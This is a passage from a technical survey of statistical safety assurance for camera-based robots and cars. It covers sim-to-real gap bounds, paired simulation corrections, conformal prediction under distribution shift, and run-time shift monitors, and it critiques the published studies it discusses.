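Checks against actual drives are still small. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructs a 450-metre residential street in Munich from a research car's recording. It compares the real drive with two simulated versions, one in plain CARLA and one with images from Gaussian splatting, and calls the comparison preliminary. A good match is evidence only about that street in the recorded conditions, so a safety claim that covers other streets still needs real images from them. Reconstructions do make it easy to pair each real image with a simulated one.

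### Bounding the gap with paired tests

Testers can use such pairs to measure the gap. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this for the motion of two kinds of robot. They sent a real robot to a random position, gave it a random command and recorded where it was one time step later. They then calculated where a simple model predicted it would be. The estimated gap, Λ, is the largest difference observed between the real and predicted positions over N such pairs.

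Λ is the largest difference among the N pairs. With confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the difference in a new pair is at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the zero-failure bound again, because none of the N differences exceeds Λ. The bound requires all pairs, including the new one, to be drawn independently from the same distribution of states and commands.

| | Robotarium robots | Four-legged robot |
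|---|---|---|
| Paired steps used | 600 | 100 |
| Probability that a new difference is within Λ | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Later hardware runs | 40 of 40 successful | 10 of 10 successful |

Akella and colleagues added a random disturbance of up to Λ to every step of the model and looked for controllers that steered the model past obstacles to a goal. They accepted a controller once simulation showed, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed at least 99% of the time. The accepted controllers worked on the real robots without further tuning.

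The hardware runs are encouraging, but the guarantee for a single step doesn't carry over to a whole run. A task can last 200 steps. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, the union bound on the chance of exceeding it at least once during the run is 100%, which is uninformative. The simulated disturbances are random at each step, so they largely cancel out, whereas a real robot might consistently drift to the left. At 90% confidence, the 40 successful runs imply a failure probability of at most 5.6%, and the four-legged robot's 10 runs imply at most 21%.

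These robots read their own positions directly, so the study doesn't involve a camera. The same idea can be applied to perception, however. Let Λ bound the distance between the network's percepts for a real image and for the rendered image of the same state. If the simulated percept lies within r − Λ of the disc's centre and the two percepts differ by at most Λ, the real percept lies within r of the centre. Therefore

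P(real percept outside M) ≤ P(simulated percept further than r − Λ from the centre) + P(difference greater than Λ).

Simulation can determine the first term very precisely. The second term requires real images from the roads and weather in the claim, and 230 pairs are enough to bound it at 1% with 90% confidence. The gap also reduces how much of the disc's radius is left for the network's errors in simulation. For the lane-keeping car half a metre off centre, the radius is about 0.08, so a gap of 0.05 leaves 0.03 for those errors.

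Like a single error margin, a single Λ has to cover the worst state. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead computes a gap that varies with the state and the control input. Its bound applies only to the average next state, not to each possible one.

### Correcting a simulated average

Often the tester wants an average, such as the share of percepts inside M or the share of successful runs. The tester then needs to bound only the average difference between simulation and reality, not the largest one.

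This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a small set of measurements with many cheap predictions. Let Yᵢ be the result of real test i and fᵢ the result of the matching simulation. With n pairs and N further simulations, the estimate of the real average is

(average of f over the N further simulations) + (average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n pairs).

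The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the method assumes nothing about the simulator's accuracy. It does assume that all the test conditions are drawn independently from the distribution in the claim, and that the real tests are a random selection of those conditions. For conformance, Yᵢ is 1 if the real percept lies in M(x) and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is defined the same way for the rendered image.

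Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this with a robot arm that picks up objects. One controller had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects, with a score between 0 and 1 for each. Over repeated random selections of 60 real objects, the average real score was 0.246 and the average simulated score for the same objects was 0.188. A further 700 simulated objects averaged 0.174. The corrected estimate is therefore

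0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

The uncertainty of this estimate depends mainly on how much the difference Y − f varies from pair to pair, so simulation helps if the difference varies less than Y itself. The other controller in the next table, π₀, is a general-purpose robot model trained further on seven objects. The figures are for 60 real trials and 90% confidence.

| Test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − f | Hardware trials saved |
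|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, 700 further simulations | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions, 2,100 further simulations | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions, 2,100 further simulations | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last row, the robot nearly always succeeded and the simulator couldn't predict its few failures, so subtracting the simulated score only added noise. This is a bad sign for safety testing, where engineers hope for success rates this high.

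The experiment also departs from the method's main assumption. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, but the additional simulations used digital objects from another collection, because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists. For π₀ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the real objects' models and 0.772 on the other collection. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, compared with an average real score of 0.825. If the second collection is harder, the estimate is too low for the real objects, and the stated confidence doesn't account for this.

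### How much real testing can simulation replace?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use nearly the same estimate but multiply every simulated result by a weight. A poor simulator gets a weight near zero, so it does little harm. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the formula to language tasks, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

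(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)) · Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulations, this approaches (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n, so simulation can replace at most a share ρ² of the real tests. A correlation of 0.5 saves at most a quarter of them and a correlation of 0.9 saves at most 81%.

Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The closest distance to another vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995 between real drives and their simulated counterparts. By combining 138 real drives, their simulated counterparts and 781 further simulations, they got an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives.

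For a four-legged robot's speed control, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. Training a small model on 50 of the 200 real trials to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper estimates that, with this model, 145 real trials would give as precise a result as 200 without simulation. Adding the 50 training trials brings the total to 195, so the method saves only 5 trials. The reported variance is consistent with this small saving, at only 6% lower than without simulation.

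The formula also shows why these methods help less with rare failures. In the wet-reflection example, the network fails on 0.1% of simulated images and 1.1% of real ones. Even if every simulated failure also occurs on the matching real image, ρ² is only 0.09, so simulation can replace at most 9% of the real tests. Simulated tests give no information about failures the simulator can't reproduce. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

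Badithela and colleagues also object that *Sim2Val*'s confidence intervals use a variance estimated from the same few pairs, so the intervals may contain the true average less often than stated. In their experiments, which used a second simulator in place of reality, coverage sometimes fell as they added simulations. Their method avoids this by using intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which is one reason its savings are smaller.

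The two approaches to the gap work best with different simulators. If a simulator always gives a success rate ten percentage points too high, a method that bounds the gap has to subtract the full ten points as a safety margin, while a paired correction removes the error exactly. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) finds that the best simulator for Badithela and colleagues' method is the one whose difference from reality is most constant, even if that difference is large.

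### Perceive with Confidence in simulated and real rooms

Dixit and colleagues' study of the four-legged robot among chairs is a good test of these questions because they calibrated the perception component in simulation and then used it on hardware. A longer version of the study appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in November 2025.

The calibration used 400 simulated rooms, each eight by eight metres, with one to five chairs. The chairs were digital models of real furniture. The guaranteed safety rate of 85%, with 99% confidence, holds only if new rooms come from the same distribution as these 400.

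The real rooms differed from the calibration rooms: they contained four to eight chairs of types that the calibration hadn't included, and a real sensor recorded them. In the longer version of *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues explain that they used depth measurements instead of colour images because depth differs less between simulation and reality. This is a sensible precaution, but they didn't measure the remaining gap or add a margin for it. The 85% is therefore guaranteed only for simulated rooms, and the 27 safe trials out of 30 are separate evidence that it may also hold for real ones.

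The guarantee does cover a change of planner. In simulation, Dixit and colleagues made the planner give ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal, which led the robot to different viewpoints. The share of rooms with a missed obstacle rose only from 0% to 2% with the worst-viewpoint calibration, but from 54% to 64% with the calibration that averages over viewpoints.

A change in the rooms is more serious. When Mei and colleagues turned the simulated chairs to random angles and checked more viewpoints, the required margin rose from 0.75 to 1.10 metres. The hardware trials used a margin of 0.73 metres, which came from the calibration without turned chairs. If the real chairs stood at odd angles, that margin may have been too small.

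The larger margin often left the robot stuck, so the longer version also calibrates a network that predicts the shape of the occupied space instead of drawing boxes. With this network, the robot reached its goal far more often in 100 simulated rooms and still had no collisions.

### When the reference is wrong

In tests on real images, the tester has to measure the true state, which introduces measurement errors that simulation avoids. In the real rooms, a motion-capture system recorded the positions of the chairs. When Mei and colleagues raised the robot's target speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second, recording this data delayed the robot so much that it couldn't reach the target. They therefore reported only collisions and arrivals for the fast trials, so the number of missed obstacles in those trials is unknown.

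Errors in the reference position can look like errors of the network. Suppose an approximation allows ten centimetres of error and the network's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five centimetres. About 4.6% of percepts then lie outside the approximation. If the reference position has independent errors of the same size, the measured difference has a standard deviation of 7.1 centimetres, and 16% of percepts appear to lie outside.

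A timing error has a similar effect. If the clocks of the camera and the reference system differ by 50 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is 7.5 centimetres away from its recorded position. For a car at 25 metres per second, the difference is 1.25 metres along the road.

Reference errors can also hide failures. If the reference comes from a second network that processes the same images, both networks may mistake the same tar seam for a lane marking, and their outputs will match even though both are wrong. A reference from a different kind of sensor, such as an accurate GPS receiver, is less likely to share the camera's errors.

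Checking only the apparent failures by hand makes the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 10,000 images. Reference errors hide 20 of these failures and make 50 correct percepts look wrong, so the test shows 130 failures. Engineers who review the 130 will remove the 50 false ones and report a rate of 0.8%, although the true rate is 1%. To estimate the number of hidden failures, they also have to review a random sample of the images that passed.

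If the reference error never exceeds a known limit e, the tester can use a stricter test. For an approximation that allows the true value plus or minus r, a percept passes only if it lies within r − e of the reference. Every percept that passes then conforms to the approximation, though some percepts that conform will fail. For example, if r is ten centimetres and e is three, the percept must lie within seven centimetres of the reference.

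Paired corrections don't remove errors in the reference system, because they treat the real result as the truth. If the reference system misses one failure in five, the corrected estimate of the failure rate will be a fifth too low, however many simulations the tester adds.

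## What remains of the guarantee when conditions change?

The bound covers only the conditions in which engineers recorded the test images, even when those images come from a real camera and the reference positions are accurate. If the car later drives in more rain, in another city or with a new camera, the bound still holds for the old conditions but no longer applies to the car's current ones.

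A change in conditions can alter how often each situation occurs or how well the network performs in a given situation. A wetter season mainly alters the frequencies, because the network receives more rainy images but handles each one as before. A scratched lens alters the network's performance because it changes the image for every position, so none of the error rates measured with a clear lens still apply. A new city usually alters both the frequencies and the performance.

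A new controller changes the mix of situations without any change in the network, the camera or the road. Suppose 0.2% of percepts lie outside the approximation when the car is within 30 centimetres of the lane centre, and 5% when it is further out. If the controller keeps the car within 30 centimetres for 98% of the time, the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.3%.

A gentler controller lets the car drift further before correcting, and keeps it within 30 centimetres only 80% of the time. The failure rate is then 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.2%, four times as high.

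Dixit and colleagues point out that calibration can itself change which images a robot records, a problem they call "closed-loop distribution shift". Engineers record images along the robot's usual routes and use them to widen the boxes around obstacles. With the wider boxes, the robot keeps further away from the obstacles, so it records them from viewpoints that the calibration images may not include. Dixit and colleagues' method therefore calibrates for the worst viewpoint in each room.

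### From an old proof to a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues ask what a safety proof from one environment is worth in another, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. An environment E is here a probability distribution over everything besides the system's state that affects the image. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a model from data. As in the braking study, they turn the counts of percepts in each state cell into an interval Markov decision process.
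2. Verify the model. PRISM computes the lowest probability, over everything the intervals allow, that a run meets the requirement φ. This lower limit is 1 − β.
3. Validate the model in a new environment E′. They record new percepts together with the true states, and calculate the probability 1 − γ that the error rates in E′ lie within the old intervals.

The first two steps give a guarantee for the old environment:

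P_data( P_run in E(φ) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability concerns a single run and the outer one concerns the data collection. The third step replaces the outer probability:

P_belief( P_run in E′(φ) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − γ.

With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, this means a 90% chance that at least 70% of runs in the new environment succeed. The 90% is a degree of belief that depends on the new data and on what the engineer assumed before seeing them, whereas 1 − α is a frequency over repeated data collections. (In the published statement of the second guarantee, the inner probability refers to the old environment, which must be a misprint because the proof uses the new one.) A low 1 − γ shows only that the old proof probably doesn't apply in E′, not that the system is unsafe there.

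### One cell and 28 images

The belief about each cell is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. It has one parameter for each possible percept. Peper and colleagues start with every parameter at 1, which treats all lists as equally likely, then add to each parameter the number of times its percept occurs in the new data.

In the mountain car example, a percept can fall into one of 11 error ranges. In one cell, the first five ranges occur 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 times in the new data, and the other six never occur. Adding one to each count gives the parameters 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8, followed by six ones, which add up to 39. The expected probability of the fourth range is therefore 12/39, or 31%, although it made up 11 of the 28 observations, or 39%.

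To score the cell, they draw many random lists from this distribution and calculate the share in which all 11 probabilities lie within the old intervals. If the old interval for the fourth error runs from 25% to 50%, that error's probability lies within it in about 77% of the draws, and the other ten intervals can only lower the score.

The starting assumption matters a lot with so few images. Seven of the 11 possible errors never occurred, yet together they have an expected probability of 7/39, or 18%. With 280 images in the same proportions, that probability would fall to 2.4%.

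The effect on the score can be large. The mountain car's model uses 100 images per cell, so at α = 5% the exact interval for the rate of an error that never occurred among them runs from zero to 5.9%. Seven errors did not occur in the 28 new images, and the chance that all seven have rates below 5.9% is only 46%. If none of the seven occurred in the old data either, the cell can't score above 46%, even if the environment hasn't changed. With 280 new images instead of 28, this limit practically disappears.

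### Results in unchanged and shifted conditions

In the main experiment, a simulated agent crosses a 12-by-12-unit square towards a waypoint. It must come within two units of the waypoint in 100 steps without touching either of two walls. The agent knows its own position exactly, but its estimate of the waypoint's position contains random noise. The experiment uses no camera or neural network. The model has 576 cells with 200 estimates each.

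The verified probability of success ranges from 69% for a start in the far corner to 84% for the nearest of the ten starting points. Every simulated run in unchanged conditions succeeded. The verified figures are lower because PRISM calculates them using the worst error rates that the intervals allow and the worst position within each cell.

To create new environments, Peper and colleagues added a constant bias to the agent's estimates.

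| | Four unchanged environments | Ten shifted environments |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the estimates | 0 | 2.45 to 3.00 |
| Runs that succeeded | 100% | 50.5% down to 2.5% |
| Validity score, 1 − γ | 65% to 78% | 0% |

Engineers can strengthen one guarantee by weakening the other. A smaller α widens the intervals, so a new environment is more likely to fall within them, but the wider intervals also include worse cases, which lowers the safety that PRISM verifies.

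The verified figures depend heavily on the grid. When the cells shrank from 1 unit wide to 0.5, the verified probability of success rose from 3.6% to 99.98%. The 99.98% is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 84% above, which come from the same cell width and the same α. The table of shifted environments uses a different lower limit, 58%. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

### Weak points of the validity score

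The clean separation in the table is largely due to the choice of environments. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as changed only if its success rate was clearly below the verified limit of 58%. They left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't label them by this criterion. At the smallest bias in the table, about half of the runs fail, so ten trial runs would include at least one failure with a probability of 99.9%, without any model. Detecting a shift that lowers the success rate from 100% to 95% would be harder and more useful, but the experiment provides no evidence on that.

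They suggest that a threshold such as 50% would separate the two groups perfectly. But in the test of different cell sizes, which apparently used data from unchanged conditions, the scores were between 31% and 46%, so that threshold would have rejected all of them.

The reported score is also the median over all cells, which the theorem doesn't cover. Peper and colleagues describe the theorem as a guarantee for their most cautious version, which uses the lowest score of any cell. They prefer the median because cells with little data get very low scores. But if roadworks made a network fail in 40% of the cells, the median would still come from the other 60%.

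Even the lowest cell score overstates the chance that the old proof applies to the new environment, because the proof applies only if every cell the system may visit fits its intervals. The method forms a separate belief about each cell, so the chance that they all fit is the product of their scores. If 100 cells have a median score of 78%, the lower half alone brings this product down to at most four in a million. If the method used this product as its test, it would reject even the unchanged environment. A belief of 95% in the whole model would require an average score above 99.9% in those 100 cells, and therefore far more images in each cell.

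The first step has a similar gap, because the published algorithm divides α among the percepts in one cell but not among the 576 cells. At α = 5%, up to 29 cells on average may contain a false interval, so the intervals don't establish 95% confidence in the whole model. They also lack the extra width that Cleaveland and colleagues add to account for differences within a cell.

A second experiment uses the mountain car with a neural network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. The paper reports a verified probability for two starting states, 99.9% in both cases. Both states are only about three or four steps from the goal, with the car already near top speed. The paper reports no validity score for images with a different noise level, so it doesn't show how well the method detects a change in camera images.

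Direct testing would again give a stronger result from the same effort. If a thousand runs in the new environment all succeed, the failure probability there is at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With the three-step method, however, an engineer can prove a different requirement by rerunning PRISM on the same intervals and keeping the validity scores.

### Reweighting when the new mix is known

Some methods can carry a guarantee over without labelled data from the new conditions, if the engineer knows enough about the change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct a conformal bound for a change in the mix of situations. Each old observation in situation x receives the weight

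w(x) = (frequency of x in the new conditions) / (frequency of x in the old conditions).

The bound is then a weighted quantile of the old errors. For the gentler controller above, an image from within 30 centimetres of the centre gets a weight of 0.80/0.98 = 0.82, and one from further out gets 0.20/0.02 = 10.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the ordinary method covered 90.2% of new measurements from the same mix but only 82.2% from a shifted mix. Reweighting raised coverage of the shifted mix to 90.8%.

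The price is a smaller effective sample, for which they give a common rule of thumb:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Of 1,000 images recorded with the first controller, about 20 come from further out. With the weights above, the 1,000 images count as about 377 equally weighted ones, and the engineer still has only those 20 images of the outer positions. The method also counts the new image, with its own weight, as a possible infinite error. An outer image has a weight of 10 in a total of 1,010, so the method gives no finite bound there for an error rate below 1%. Without a shift, 1,000 images give a finite bound for error rates down to 0.1%.

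The method requires that the errors in any given situation stay the same, so it does not cover a scratched lens. It also requires that every new situation occurred in the old data, because reweighting images of dry roads gives no evidence about snow. The engineer must also know the weights, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that this requirement has held back practical use, especially when x has many dimensions. Finding the weights is hopeless for a mix of camera images but manageable for a mix of positions and headings, because a simulator or a log of the new controller's drives can supply that mix.

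According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), the standard method also assumes that the new mix doesn't depend on the calibration data. Engineers can easily overlook this assumption, but one who uses those data to tune the controller violates it and needs a version of the method designed for such feedback.

### Allowing for any shift up to a limit

Robust conformal prediction requires a limit on how much conditions can change, but the engineer needn't know what will change. The size of the change can be measured by the total variation distance ε, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. If the failure probability was 5% before the change, it is at most 5% + ε afterward. To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ under the new conditions, the engineer has to calibrate for δ −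 ε under the old ones.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this to predict during a run whether a system will meet its requirement. In a small example, they add random noise to the simulated height of an F-16 and raise the noise's standard deviation from 3 to 3.5 feet after calibration. They set δ to 20% and ε to 0.142, so the margin comes from about the 94th percentile of the old errors instead of the 80th. In 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, only the robust version reached the 80% target.

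If ε is as large as δ, the method gives no finite bound, however much old data there is. Even below that limit, the number of runs grows quickly, since the method needs at least

(1 − δ + ε) / (δ − ε)

of them. For δ = 20%, that is 4 runs without a shift, 17 at ε = 0.142 and 99 at ε = 0.19.

The two lane-keeping controllers show how cautious the robust limit is. Their positions differ by ε = 0.18 because the gentler controller is further out 20% of the time, compared with 2% for the other. The robust limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.3% + 18%, or about 18%, while the known mix gives 1.2%. The robust limit is so much higher because it covers the case where the network fails on every additional image.

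It is also unclear how to obtain ε. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues estimate it by comparing runs from the old and new conditions, which is reasonable for checking their algorithm. They acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly. An engineer with enough runs from the new conditions to estimate ε could calibrate on them directly, while an engineer without such runs would have to assume a value for ε.

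### When the system's own updates cause the shift

Engineers sometimes control the size of the change themselves. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that plans its path around a pedestrian and stays outside a radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path. When the radius is very large, the pedestrian hardly reacts to the car, so the recorded deviations from the prediction are small. If engineers then adopt the small radius that these data suggest, the car drives closer and the pedestrian reacts more strongly than in any recorded run.

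Their remedy is to add a margin for the change of plan:

rⱼ₊₁ = qⱼ + β · ‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖.

Here qⱼ is the radius calibrated under the current plan πⱼ, and β limits how much the pedestrian's path can change when the plan changes by one unit. The formula is circular, because the new plan πⱼ₊₁ depends on the new radius. If the plan changes by at most L for each unit of radius, and κ = β · L is below 1, a shrinking radius can follow the rule

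rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κ · rⱼ) / (1 + κ).

In an experiment with six simulated drones, κ is 0.6, the first radius is 8 metres and the first calibration gives 1.31 metres. The next radius is (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius is 1.02 metres.

In the pedestrian experiment, which used 1,000 runs per update, the method's coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout. Coverage under plain recalibration, which leaves out the margin, fell to almost zero in the early updates and recovered only when the radius had settled. With the drones, the difference hardly mattered, and no method led to a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions among themselves, so they behaved much the same whatever the first one did.

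The guarantee requires an initial radius that is already safe and a valid upper limit on how strongly others react. A further theorem, that the radius converges to a stable value, requires κ to be below one third. The drone experiment doesn't meet this condition, so the convergence observed there doesn't follow from the theorem.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the idea to controllers that react to the current state instead of following a fixed plan. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to several machines that adjust their margins together.

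The pedestrian study is about how other road users move, not about camera errors. For a perception component, the corresponding limit would be on how much its error can grow when the car moves a centimetre. A network's error can change abruptly between neighbouring viewpoints, so an engineer would have to measure this limit before relying on it.

The simplest alternative is to test complete runs of the changed system from scratch, as Tabbara and colleagues do with their safety filters. The next table compares the information each method requires.

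| Method | What may change | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian validation | anything | percepts and true states from every relevant cell in the new conditions |
| Reweighting | the mix of situations | the new and old frequency of each situation |
| Robust conformal prediction | anything, up to a limit | the size of the change, which must be below the permitted failure rate |
| Margin for policy updates | the system's own plan | how strongly others react, and a safe first plan |
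| Worst-viewpoint calibration | the route and the planner | that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms |
| New runs | anything | the results of enough runs in the new conditions |

### Monitoring during operation

All of these methods need information about the change before the system relies on the guarantee. A run-time monitor is meant to catch changes that nobody expected. It can't check conformance directly, because the true state is unknown during operation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists indirect signs of an error that a monitor can use instead, such as disagreement with a redundant component, conflict with known facts about the scene, sudden jumps between successive images, and unusual activity inside the network. Each of these signs misses some errors. For example, looking for sudden jumps won't reveal that a network places the car 30 centimetres too far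 left in every image, because the error stays the same.

An alarm about an unusual image is weak evidence about safety. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give the example of an unusual picture of a stop sign, which may or may not invalidate a proof that a car avoids collisions. They monitor the proof's assumptions instead. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption holds, and engineers calibrate it so that when it outputs 90%, the assumption holds nine times out of ten. If a proof needs two independent assumptions, each with 90% confidence, the combined confidence is 81%. In tests with a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones.

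Monitoring an assumption works only if violating it usually leads to a failure. Conformance meets this condition poorly. Near the lane centre, a monitor checking conformance to the first lane-keeping approximation would have raised the alarm almost constantly, although the car was in no danger.

### How late a warning comes

A monitor needs time to distinguish a real change from chance. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, analyse monitors that work like a gambler. The monitor gives each new image a score, such as the network's confidence, and ranks it among the scores of a fixed reference set. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. The monitor raises the alarm when the money reaches 1/α units, which is 100 units for α = 1%. As long as nothing has changed, no bet is profitable on average, so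 the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

This limits false alarms over an unlimited period, apart from a small chance that the reference set is unrepresentative. But earlier monitors of this kind lose money while conditions are normal and must win it back after a change. In one, the typical detection delay was about nine times longer when the change came after 4,000 normal images. The new method holds back part of the money for bets that start later, and it detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal images. Its delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that no method with the same control of false alarms can avoid this.

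A rough calculation shows what this means for a car. Suppose that after a change the gambler's money grows by 5% per image, and that α is 1%. If the change comes after t₀ normal images, the delay is about

(ln 100 + ln t₀) / ln 1.05

images, leaving out smaller terms. At ten images a second, a change after one hour of normal driving triggers the alarm after about 310 images, or 31 seconds. After a year of nonstop driving, it takes 50 seconds.

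Even this is optimistic, because the theory assumes independent images. Half a minute in a tunnel gives 300 similar scores, which can look like a lasting change even if the reference set contains tunnels. If the monitor uses only one image every ten seconds to avoid this, a change that occurs after an hour of driving takes about 36 minutes to detect.

Mild changes may never trigger an alarm, because the bets must allow for the limited size of the reference set. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, the simplest such allowance is 4.3 percentage points. The monitor then cannot detect a change that moves the average rank from 50% to 54%, however long it runs. A change can also affect the percepts without affecting the score, or the other way round.

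Expected changes cause the opposite problem because they trigger unnecessary alarms. *WATCH* (2025) adds weights like those of Tibshirani and colleagues to this kind of monitor, so it can test hypotheses other than "nothing has changed", such as "only the known mix of situations has shifted".

These delays are acceptable when perception deteriorates slowly, for example as a lens gets dirtier over weeks, because an early warning gives engineers time to collect new data or retrain the network. They are too long for a sudden failure. If the lane-keeping car is half a metre off centre when its percepts switch to the wrong sign, it leaves the lane in less than eight seconds.
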